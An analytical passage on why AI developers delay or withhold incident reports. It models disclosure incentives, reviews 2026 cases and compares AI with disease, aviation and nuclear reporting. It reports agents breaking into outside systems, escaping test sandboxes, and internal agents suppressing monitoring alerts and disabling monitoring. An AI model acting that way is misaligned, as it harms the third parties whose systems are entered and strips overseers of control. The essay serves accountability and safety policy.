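Confidentiality lowers D because customers and journalists don't see the report. Its drawback is that the report reaches a regulator or coordinator but not the public. A safe harbour, which is a legal promise that nobody will use a good-faith report against the reporter, also lowers D by removing some of the legal risk. Aviation has long relied on such promises.

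Independent monitoring raises q, the chance of discovery, but doesn't change the threshold. If volunteers searching the web increase q from 20% to 60%, a company with a threshold of 50% will switch from silence to publishing without any change in the law. The volunteers don't have to find most incidents to have this effect, as long as companies believe they might.

Nobody has measured D or F for an AI company, and the companies can only guess at q. The calculation also leaves out any benefit from a reputation for honesty, which would lower the threshold. It is still useful for comparing policies, because the direction of each policy's effect doesn't depend on the exact figures.

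### Waiting for rivals to go first

*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) describes the reluctance to share incidents as a collective action problem. A developer expects sharing to hurt its reputation, especially if it can't trust its competitors to share similar incidents. The table applies the figures above to two developers with identical costs.

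| Chance of being found out | If the rival publishes | If the rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Stay silent | Stay silent |
| 33% to 50% | Publish | Stay silent |
| Above 50% | Publish | Publish |

In the middle row, each developer would publish if it were sure that the other would. Both publishing and both staying silent are stable outcomes, and a single disclosure can move the pair from silence to publishing. A rule that binds every developer would have the same effect, so a company might sensibly support mandatory reporting even if it wouldn't report alone. In the top row, being sure that the other will publish doesn't change a developer's choice.

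Avin and colleagues say governments could require incident sharing. They suggest, as Brundage and colleagues did, that until then developers report incidents anonymously to a trusted third party. Anonymity keeps a developer from looking worse than a rival that doesn't report, but only if readers can't guess which developer filed the report.

### What outsiders infer from silence

The calculation assumes that silence does a developer no harm until somebody discovers the incident. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, that if outsiders know a firm holds information, they can immediately infer from its silence that the information is unfavorable.

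Suppose five developers have had 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 serious incidents. Outsiders know these five numbers and that each developer has counted its own incidents, but not which developer has which number. Publishing is free, and nobody can publish a false figure. If everyone keeps quiet, outsiders assume each developer has had the average, 4, so the developers with 0 and 2 gain by publishing. Outsiders then know that the silent ones have 4, 6 or 8 and assume 6, so the developer with 4 publishes too. The remaining two average 7, so the developer with 6 publishes. The last developer gains nothing from silence, because everyone can work out that it has had 8.

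Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, showed in 1985 that this chain can stop early when outsiders are unsure whether a firm has the information. Suppose each developer has a 50% chance of never having searched its logs, in which case it has no number to publish and can't prove that it has none. Developers that have counted 0, 2 or 4 incidents still publish. Those that have counted 6 or 8 do better to stay silent, because outsiders should now guess that a silent developer has had about 4.9 incidents, averaging over those that counted 6 or 8 and those that never looked.

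The AI industry in 2026 was much closer to Dye's case, because outsiders didn't know which companies had searched their test records, or when. Nolan noted that OpenAI's statement about the wiki omitted what the company had known and when it had found out. Whatever the reason, the omission left outsiders uncertain about both.

California sued OpenAI in November. The complaint says the company told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state said this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

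Many of the 80 cases may be minor. But the public now knows OpenAI has records of cases it hasn't described, and people will tend to assume the worst about them. If most are minor, OpenAI would probably gain by publishing a list.

### Why it can pay not to look

Some legal duties give developers a reason not to look for incidents. Suppose a developer hasn't noticed an incident that its agents caused, and outsiders have a 40% chance of finding it. If the developer searches its logs and finds the incident, it would lose 10 by publishing. If it stayed silent, it would lose 30 if outsiders exposed the incident, or 12 on average, so it is better off publishing. If it never searches and outsiders expose the incident, it can truthfully say that it didn't know. Suppose this halves the loss to 15. The developer then loses only 6 on average, so it is better off not searching, even if a search is free.

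A reporting duty that starts when the company becomes aware of an incident doesn't solve this. A fine for concealment might raise F to 60 for a company that knew about the incident, but a company that never looked for incidents would still expect to pay 6. The deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice run from awareness, so a signatory that discovers an April incident in July can still report it on time.

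Lawmakers could make searching a better choice than ignorance in two ways. They could allow confidential reporting, which might reduce D to 4, or they could treat a failure to search as seriously as concealment, which would raise the loss from ignorance to 12. The most direct version of the second approach would require companies to search test records at fixed intervals and publish how many runs they searched. The calculation exaggerates the temptation not to search, because it leaves out the benefit of fixing a fault before it causes something worse.

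Anthropic's experience suggests that the temptation to hold reports back is real, though. According to Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity tests after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July about Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The earliest dated from April.

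Gallagher, Manson and Robertson reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said many in the field would see the lapse as sloppy and that a mainstream security company might face lawsuits for similar mistakes. They also quoted Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, who said that Anthropic had found the hacks "because they started looking for them". Martin's criticism may be fair, but it fell on a company that had searched its records, while developers that hadn't searched theirs had no findings to be criticised for that week.

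The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes OpenAI's claim that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, and presents this as evidence of alarming gaps in the company's monitoring. If the court agrees, developers who say they did not know about an incident will face greater legal risk.

### OpenAI's silence about the wiki

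In a statement on 5 September, OpenAI defended its silence about the wiki activity by saying that it was a research matter and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. OpenAI contrasted it with the Hugging Face attack, a security matter that the company had disclosed "the very next day". Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* printed the statement in full.

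On this account, OpenAI stayed silent because of how it classified the event. The calculation gives another explanation for both decisions. Hugging Face had announced the break-in five days before OpenAI did and had evidence pointing to an OpenAI server, so q was close to 1 and OpenAI had little to gain from silence. The wiki was nearly dormant, and nobody outside OpenAI had connected it to the company. D had also risen by August, because a second story about agents using somebody else's website would have suggested a pattern. Engadget relayed Reuters' reporting that OpenAI kept the problem quiet while it was under pressure over Hugging Face.

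The RubyGems attack helps separate the two explanations. It was an intrusion, which is a security incident by any ordinary definition. The Standard (2026), carrying a Reuters report, listed it among the incidents that OpenAI acknowledged only after third parties had made them public. If classification had been the main obstacle, OpenAI would probably have disclosed the attack sooner. But OpenAI may not have known about its own part in the attack before then, and outsiders can't tell whether it did, which is the problem Dye raised.

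OpenAI also had a chance to mention the wiki privately. According to Nolan, Representative Pat Ryan said that he and Greg Casar asked the company after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that it refused to answer. The lack of an industry standard for publishing doesn't explain that refusal. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU.

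If OpenAI did treat the European Commission and Ryan differently, the difference in consequences would explain it. The Commission keeps reports confidential and can fine a company that doesn't file them. Ryan, a congressman in the minority, can publish whatever he receives, and in September the most he could promise was hearings if the Democrats won the House.

Nolan also reported that unnamed OpenAI employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, which does not rule out pressure from executives.

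### One fault at four companies

The summer's other disclosures allow a better comparison because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all used the same outside testing company, Irregular. Its test environment gave models internet access they weren't supposed to have. Irregular said it had notified all the relevant developers by late July. The table lists these cases in order with the other main disclosures.

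| Date in 2026 | Incident | Who published first |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Break-in at Hugging Face, model unknown | The victim |
| 21 July | The same break-in, traced to OpenAI's agents | OpenAI |
| 30 July | Three break-ins by Claude models in Irregular's tests | Anthropic |
| Early August | Unauthorised actions in the UK AI Security Institute's own tests | The institute |
| Early August | An OpenAI model's attack on a live website in an Irregular test | OpenAI |
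| 5 August | A Meta model's break-in during an Irregular test | The Information, a news site |
| 7 August | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 leaves the UK institute's sandbox | Frontier Security, a security firm |
| 4 September | OpenAI agents on the German wiki | Outside researchers |
| By 10 September | A fourth Anthropic incident | Anthropic |
| 16 September | Six OpenAI misalignment cases | OpenAI |
| 18 September | Three break-ins by Google's Gemini in Irregular's tests | The Wall Street Journal |

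Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents about a week after finding them, and Muncaster (2026) reported the fourth on 10 September in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. Eastern Eye's *After Anthropic and OpenAI, Meta says its AI hacked another company's system* covers the cases of early August. Meta confirmed its incident only after The Information reported it, according to Gold (2026) in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Meta said it was still investigating and would publish a full account when it had all the facts.

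*Chinese AI model escapes UK government testing sandbox, researchers say* (Avcioglu, 2026) attributes the discovery of Kimi K3's escape to Frontier Security, so The Indian Express was wrong to include Moonshot, the model's developer, among those that reported their own incidents. Moonshot may have had no logs of the escape to disclose, because anyone can download and run Kimi K3.

Google waited longest to disclose its incident. During a hacking game against fictional companies that shared their names with real ones, its model got into the real companies' systems. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that the model guessed passwords in one case, used credentials from a public repository in the other two, and stopped when it identified the companies as real. Google confirmed all this on 18 September, about seven weeks after Irregular's notice,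 once the Wall Street Journal had the story.

Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* reports that Google said it hadn't made the incidents public because its safety measures had worked. The Polish report *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów*, from RMF24, adds that Google didn't count the incidents as misalignment because Gemini had believed it was still inside the test. Google had told the affected companies and the federal authorities. Sydney Von Arx, who helped expose the wiki, criticised the company for disclosing late and for ruling out a more serious problem too quickly.

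Google's reason for not publishing isn't convincing. The model did stop, but only after the test environment had failed to contain it and it had entered three companies' systems. Other developers using Irregular could have learned from the incident. One of Anthropic's three incidents also ended when the model recognised a real target and stopped, and Anthropic still published it.

Rivalry doesn't explain Google's silence well either. By mid-September Google was one of the last big developers without a disclosure, so the extra penalty of 5 for looking worse than silent competitors no longer applied. If anything, Google stood to look worse by waiting. It probably saw little to gain from a bad headline when the victims already knew and the public didn't.

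OpenAI's July disclosure prompted other companies to look for incidents of their own. Anthropic began its review because of it, and Google says it learned of its own incidents when Irregular rechecked its tests after the Hugging Face news. Rivals' openness probably also made it easier for Anthropic to publish, though the timing doesn't prove this, since Irregular already knew about the incidents and might have disclosed them. For Meta and Google, the press seems to have mattered more than rivals' openness.

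On this evidence, one company's disclosure did more to encourage other disclosures than rivalry did to prevent them. But the first company to disclose did so after its victim, Hugging Face, had already announced the incident. Without that announcement, the April and May incidents might have stayed unknown for much longer, mainly because nobody was looking for them.

### Lawsuits that quote the disclosures

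Government investigations have raised both D and F. On 4 August, MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported that 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, had told OpenAI to keep everything related to the Hugging Face intrusion. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the coalition seeks transparency and accountability. Such an order also stops a company from deleting logs on its usual schedule.

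Alabama then issued a subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California followed, in September according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), or in October according to IBTimes UK. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported. Anthropic received its subpoena even though it had searched for its incidents and published them within days.

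California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, and relied partly on the company's own publications. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes two of them. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and in November it published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. Safety researchers want companies to publish such findings, but the lawsuit gives OpenAI's lawyers a good argument for delaying the next one.

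The suit also goes beyond what OpenAI admitted, alleging that the company misled the public about its safeguards. The state says OpenAI hasn't answered detailed questions about the incidents, and CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes the accusation as obstruction of the state's investigations. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and cites its technical reports and disclosure framework as evidence of good faith. Its spokesman also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major lab has identified. His complaint reflects one deterrent to reporting, the risk of looking worse than one's rivals.

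The financial threat is hard to estimate. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for the company. A court might instead count violations another way, perhaps by the number of people misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and wants the court to order changes to how the company operates. These remedies could cost far more.

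If the court treats failing to report as worse than the incidents themselves, F rises faster than D and developers have more reason to publish. If the penalties mostly follow from what a company has admitted, the next developer to find 80 incidents will probably ask its lawyers whether it has to count them.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), a group of insurers, academics and AI researchers, propose ways to give companies more reason to report incidents and less reason to withhold them. They recommend mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents and a voluntary, anonymised database at NIST for the rest. They also want governments to clarify liability and make voluntary reporting easier. More unusually, they suggest that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. Companies would then have a financial reason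 to explain what happened, at least to their insurer, and insurers could pool what they learn in a shared database.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can raise q more than anyone else because they see the transcripts. Reuters' account of the wiki relied partly on them. So the dismissal of three safety researchers, which OpenAI defended publicly on 9 October, bears on q.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account, reports that OpenAI suspected Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had used disappearing messages in their Signal chats with the outside researcher. A week later OpenAI fired all three.

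The researchers dispute OpenAI's reason for firing them. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI blamed his dealings with METR without giving details or putting anything in writing. He believes he was fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

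OpenAI's research leaders replied in a note published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, that the company generally keeps employment matters private, and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers.

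Outsiders can't tell who is right, and both accounts may be partly true. Developers have a legitimate interest in keeping model designs secret, and Anthropic also tells its employees not to share model architectures with METR. OpenAI could have been dealing with a real leak and still have frightened people who want to tell an evaluator about an incident. Without a written explanation, former colleagues of the three can't tell which conversations are safe. OpenAI could fix much of this by publishing the rule it says they broke, without discussing the individuals.

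Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened so far, and METR was among the four outside assessors OpenAI announced in November. At the end of October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats had asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to protect whistleblowers.

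### Good reasons to wait

Some delays protect people other than the developer. OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face. According to SiliconANGLE, the tips they left on the wiki included a trick that made blocked requests look like traffic to a legitimate Microsoft address. OpenAI was entitled to close such gaps before describing them, which justifies leaving out the details for a few weeks but not keeping the whole episode secret.

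Victims may not want publicity either. A company that has just lost credentials has reason to fear copycat attacks, and its customers may panic. Anthropic and Meta dealt with this by not naming the organisations their models had entered. Readers still learned what kind of fault had occurred, so a victim's privacy is rarely a good reason to withhold a report entirely.

Unfinished investigations are a stronger reason for delay. Early explanations are often wrong, and Anthropic changed its account of why its models had carried on. A company that has to correct itself may also look evasive, which adds to D. Hugging Face handled this well in July, when it announced the break-in and said it didn't know which model was responsible. Meta's promise to publish once it had all the facts is less satisfactory, because a company can always find another fact to check.

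OpenAI's main argument for not reporting the wiki incident was, in effect, that another notice would have added noise. A monthly table of minor cases, with a line for each case and the number of runs searched, would avoid that problem. The argument was weak for the wiki anyway, because thousands of agents had written to someone else's website and the owner was still owed an explanation.

None of these reasons applied to Google's case by September. Irregular said it had fixed the known faults weeks earlier, and the affected companies already knew.

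### Do developers already have enough incentive?

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in September that AI labs have enough incentive to build safely, according to a headline in The Standard. The argument has some merit. A developer whose agents break into other companies can lose customers and face investigations, and its staff may turn against it. In 2026, several developers published damaging accounts of their own failures even though no American law required them to.

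Fear of reputational damage gives a company reason to prevent incidents, but also to hide those that happen. A heavier penalty for the incident itself raises both D and F, so it may not make a developer more willing to report. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that he wants legislators to expand America's transparency laws so that the public hears of the next such incident, whichever company it comes from.

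OpenAI's reports of 16 September are the best evidence for Zuckerberg's side. Some of them described events that only insiders could see, so q was near zero and the calculation would have predicted that OpenAI would stay silent. OpenAI may have wanted to shape future standards or rebuild trust, or its researchers may have thought the findings mattered. But it published the reports only after outsiders had exposed the wiki, and it chose which cases to include. Two months later, Californians learned from a lawsuit that there had been more than 80 cases.

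## How other fields combine official reports with independent sources

Governments have hidden epidemics and nuclear plants, and pilots have kept quiet about their own mistakes, because they expected reporting to hurt them. AI companies hold reports back for much the same reason. Public health, aviation and nuclear safeguards have each spent decades checking what the responsible party reports against evidence from other sources.

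*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, rail, pesticides and healthcare. It describes a system by seven choices: its goal, who reports to whom, whether it covers safety, security or rights, how close to harm an event has to come, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's identity, and what the recipient does next. The goal largely determines the other choices. Accountability requires a recipient that can fine reporters, but that power discourages the candid reports needed for learning. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both goals, and suggest building separate ones.

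### Disease outbreaks

From 1951, international rules required governments to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of cholera, plague and yellow fever within 24 hours. Governments often didn't, according to *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases*, because they feared that other countries would restrict travel and trade, as had happened to countries that reported. WHO couldn't compel governments to report, and the rules gave it no formal right to act on reports from other sources.

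In 1997, WHO and the Canadian government started the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN). Its software gathers news articles about possible outbreaks, and analysts decide which ones deserve an alert. Keller, Blench and colleagues (2009) reported in *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance* that GPHIN was the first to pick up 56% of the 578 outbreaks that WHO verified in data from July 1998 to August 2001. The press was apparently often faster than health ministries, but the figure leaves out false alarms and outbreaks that nobody noticed.

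SARS, a previously unknown pneumonia, tested the arrangement in 2002. GPHIN picked up news of an unusual respiratory illness in Guangdong, in southern China, on 27 November. Heymann and Rodier (2004), both WHO officials, report in *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS* that WHO asked China for information on 5 and 11 December. China replied on 12 December with data on 23 influenza samples, all but one of them type B, and a case count that was normal for the season, which reassured WHO.

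China's reply was probably accurate too. Investigators later concluded that Guangdong had an influenza outbreak and the first wave of SARS at the same time, and China's data covered only the influenza. Readers could confuse Australia's Medicare and AIHW cases in a similar way.

On 10 February 2003, WHO's Beijing office received an email about a disease that had supposedly killed more than 100 people. The next day China's health ministry officially reported 300 cases and five deaths. By that count the email overstated the deaths twentyfold, but its author was right about a serious outbreak. Part of the delay in reporting happened inside China. Guangdong's government told Beijing only on 8 February, according to *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy*, which also describes how China obstructed WHO's assessment teams in early 2003. Later in February an infected doctor travelled to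 Hong Kong. SARS eventually infected more than 8,000 people in 29 countries, and *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* puts the cost at $30 billion to $100 billion.

In 2005 governments rewrote the International Health Regulations to give unofficial reports a formal role. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current procedure:

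- A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international emergency.
- WHO may take account of reports from other sources. Before acting on one, it must contact the government concerned and try to get it verified.
- The government has 24 hours to reply and to hand over the information it has.
- If the government turns down WHO's offer to collaborate and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other countries.

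Until the 2024 amendments, the last step was worded as something WHO "may" do. The new wording took effect for most countries in September 2025, though the United States rejected it. Governments must also, as far as practicable, tell WHO about risks they detect outside their territory, for example through an imported case. The moderator of DseWiki was in a similar position to a country that receives a sick traveller, but had no obvious body to tell.

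The regulations protect governments mainly through confidentiality. WHO generally can't circulate a government's report until the event meets certain conditions, such as confirmed international spread. It has little control over how other countries respond once they learn of the event. About a quarter of countries imposed trade or travel barriers during the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014, against WHO's advice.

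The new procedure faced a major test on 31 December 2019. WHO staff found a statement about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission, and the organisation's open-source platform picked up a report on ProMED, a mailing list about outbreaks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, WHO headquarters told its China office to ask the government for verification. China sent case details on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit had passed. Even so, WHO was seeking verification within a day of the first public reports. The procedure couldn't recover the time that local officials had already lost, which Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026) put at several weeks in *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*.

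Some evidence suggests that the 2005 rules sped up reporting. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* found that the lag between ProMED's reports and WHO's shrank as countries adopted the rules, although a sharp fall in 2003, before the revision, may distort the result. Outsiders' reports also need a lot of sorting. In one week of mid-2026, WHO's teams scanned about 672,000 raw signals and picked out fourteen, according to WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026).

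Researchers have also tested whether fear of losses keeps governments quiet. *Concealing Disease*, which covers outbreaks from 1996 to 2014, found that both unwillingness and inability to report caused delays. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examined meningitis reports from 54 African countries. In 1988 Saudi Arabia began requiring pilgrims to be vaccinated, and countries that reported meningitis risked extra scrutiny of their citizens. After that, about 5% of the countries stopped reporting cases each year, relative to the earlier trend. From 1996, countries that reported an epidemic could get subsidised vaccine, and about 6% more of the countries reported each year.

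The drop was steepest among countries where meningitis was less common, probably because they could more credibly claim to have none. When Laxminarayan and colleagues used measles reports as a control, the drop became only marginally significant, while the rise remained significant. A standard reporting method introduced with the vaccine may explain some of the rise, and the researchers caution that this kind of study can't prove causality. Still, it suggests that reporters respond to getting something useful in return, and AI developers currently get very little.

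Talwar and colleagues surveyed 56 field epidemiologists who worked in 19 countries and territories. Of these, 43% said that fear of punishment or blame had a high impact on reporting, and 39% said the same of pressure not to report. One recalled a tourist town that didn't want to declare a cholera outbreak. But they most often rated lack of staff as a high-impact barrier, and only 20% thought that punishing people who fail to report made a big difference. The sample is small and consists of volunteers, so the exact percentages mean little. The survey does suggest that a government, like an AI company, can fail to report an incident because someone junior kept quiet.

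### Aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend, and all 92 people aboard died. A United crew had nearly done the same thing weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

Airlines already had to report accidents when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1975 to collect voluntary reports of mistakes that had caused no accident. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA handed the system to NASA, which has no power over pilots.

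A pilot, controller or mechanic who made or saw a mistake sends NASA a report. NASA's analysts remove the names, store the rest and return a dated strip to the reporter as proof of filing. If the FAA pursues that person over the event, it can still record a violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspension if the person filed within ten days, the breach was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and the person had no violation in the previous five years. These rules are clear enough for a pilot to know in advance whether filing will help.

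Wei and Heim note that ASRS has received more than two million reports and has turned up information that no other source had. This record shows that aviation staff trust the system, but it is weaker evidence that the reports made flying safer, since aircraft and training improved over the same decades.

The railways copied the aviation system with much less success. The US rail regulator also had NASA run its confidential reporting system, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some left because they thought it ineffective, so a neutral recipient evidently isn't enough. One important difference is that rail workers can use the system only if their employer has joined, whereas pilots can report to NASA without asking anyone. Wei and Heim also credit the FAA with involving the industry early in the design of the aviation system.

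Evidence on confidentiality from other industries is mixed. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. But the survey measured intentions, and in the longer version of their paper Wei and Heim note that people fear exposure even when a system is anonymous.

Pilots' reports explain mistakes, but recorded flight data is needed to show how common they are. Many airlines copy data from their aircraft after flights, and software flags events such as an approach that was too fast or too steep. Under the American programme for collecting this data, the FAA promises not to use it to punish anyone except for crimes and deliberate acts. Since 2007 a joint programme of the FAA and the industry, which the nonprofit MITRE operates, has combined flight data from many airlines with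 staff reports and air traffic records. For example, an analyst might see from the recordings that 3% of approaches to a runway were too steep, and learn from the pilots' reports that controllers kept clearing them to descend late.

The flight data is independent of the pilot but not of the airline. That is usually good enough, because the pilot has the most to hide about a botched approach. In AI, the equivalent recordings are the transcripts, and the developer that holds them also has the most to hide.

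Merging sources can also make it possible to estimate what share of incidents the record has captured, an estimate that AI lacks. One study described by Wei and Heim estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reaching the FAA. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. The FAA's air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that had also come from elsewhere.

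Authorities can have data showing a hazard and still not act on it. On 29 January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and has no regulatory power, then found in existing records that airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, or about once for every 62 airline flights. Pilots had also been filing reports about close encounters. Before the collision, the authorities had these reports, the recorded flight tracks and the number of flights, but they did not move the helicopter route.

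The European Union made much of its confidential reporting compulsory. Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires listed staff, including pilots, engineers and controllers, to report within 72 hours. Their employer has another 72 hours to pass the report to the national authority, then normally 30 days to send preliminary findings and three months to send final ones. National authorities feed the reports, without personal details, into a central European database.

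In return, employers may not penalise staff over what they report, and governments may not normally bring proceedings over inadvertent breaches that they know of only through a report. The protection doesn't cover wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of obvious risks. Unlike the AI laws, these rules give individual employees, as well as the company, a duty to report. A pilot who reports is obeying the law, which makes it harder for an airline to treat the report as disloyalty. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had no similar legal duty to talk to METR.

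### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries which have renounced nuclear weapons aren't building them. Around 180 governments have agreed to declare all their nuclear material and to report changes in their stocks. Inspectors verify the declarations by counting and weighing material, taking samples, and using seals and cameras. The basic check is a sum:

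*missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 180 kg and ends with 517 kg is missing 3 kg. Some of that is measurement error. The IAEA counts 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. At a plant that processes 8 tonnes a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs, so inspectors also need cameras and seals. The government supplies most of the figures, so its books can balance while it runs a secret plant elsewhere.

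After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had a large nuclear weapons programme, some of it at the same complex where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had been routinely inspecting declared material. In practice, the agency had mostly checked whether declarations were correct and had done little to find out whether they were complete.

The agency did better in North Korea. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took surface samples at the site. One form of plutonium decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years, so laboratories could use the ratio between the two to work out when the plutonium was last purified. The samples indicated several operations. American satellite photographs then showed two sites that looked like undeclared stores for the waste. The IAEA asked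 to inspect them in February 1993, and in March North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Combining the sources exposed a false declaration but couldn't stop the programme, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

The first public evidence of Iran's undisclosed nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak came from an exile group opposed to the government, which named them in August 2002. IAEA officials visited Natanz the following February. The group had an obvious political motive, so it mattered that the IAEA could check its claims. Iran argued that it hadn't yet been obliged to declare the Natanz enrichment plant, because its agreement required design details only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. AI developers could make a similar argument based on the EU AI Act's exclusion for pre-market testing.

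After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, the IAEA's members agreed in 1997 on an additional protocol that governments can choose to adopt. Those that do must declare much more, including research and the manufacture of certain equipment, and give inspectors access at 24 hours' notice or less. The agency also studies commercial satellite images, trade data and scientific papers. When these don't match a declaration, it asks the government to explain and can then ask for access. If the answers are inadequate, its board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

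The IAEA protects commercial and technical secrets but grants no immunity, because its safeguards exist to catch cheating. To learn from ordinary operating mishaps, it collects reports through separate channels. Wei and Heim count three, for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors.

### What AI shares with these fields and what it lacks

| | Disease | Aviation | Nuclear safeguards | Frontier AI |
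|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Nearly 200 governments | Very many individual staff, and their employers | Around 180 governments | A small number of developers |
| Evidence outside their control | Patients and laboratories abroad; news | Radar tracks; wreckage | Samples; satellite images | Victims' logs; public web pages; users' posts |
| Who can demand an answer | WHO, without penalties | Regulators and accident investigators | The IAEA, backed by the Security Council | Regulators and prosecutors, each within one jurisdiction |
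| How long a lesson stays useful | Years or decades | Decades | Decades | Perhaps months for one model's quirks |

AI companies respond to reporting rules much as other organizations do, including by using gaps in them. Some American states used to exempt breaches of encrypted data from notification. Wei and Heim cite research showing that companies in those states didn't report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about breaches. A developer that classifies an event as "research" or "not a security incident" is using a similar gap, whether or not it means to.

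Near misses probably outnumber harmful incidents in AI, as they do in other fields. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Evidence about AI is at least as scattered as evidence about pesticides, where poison centres, doctors, farm workers and several government departments each see part of the damage. The US handles some scattered reports through the National Response Center, a single contact point that passes reports of oil spills, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea to the right agency.

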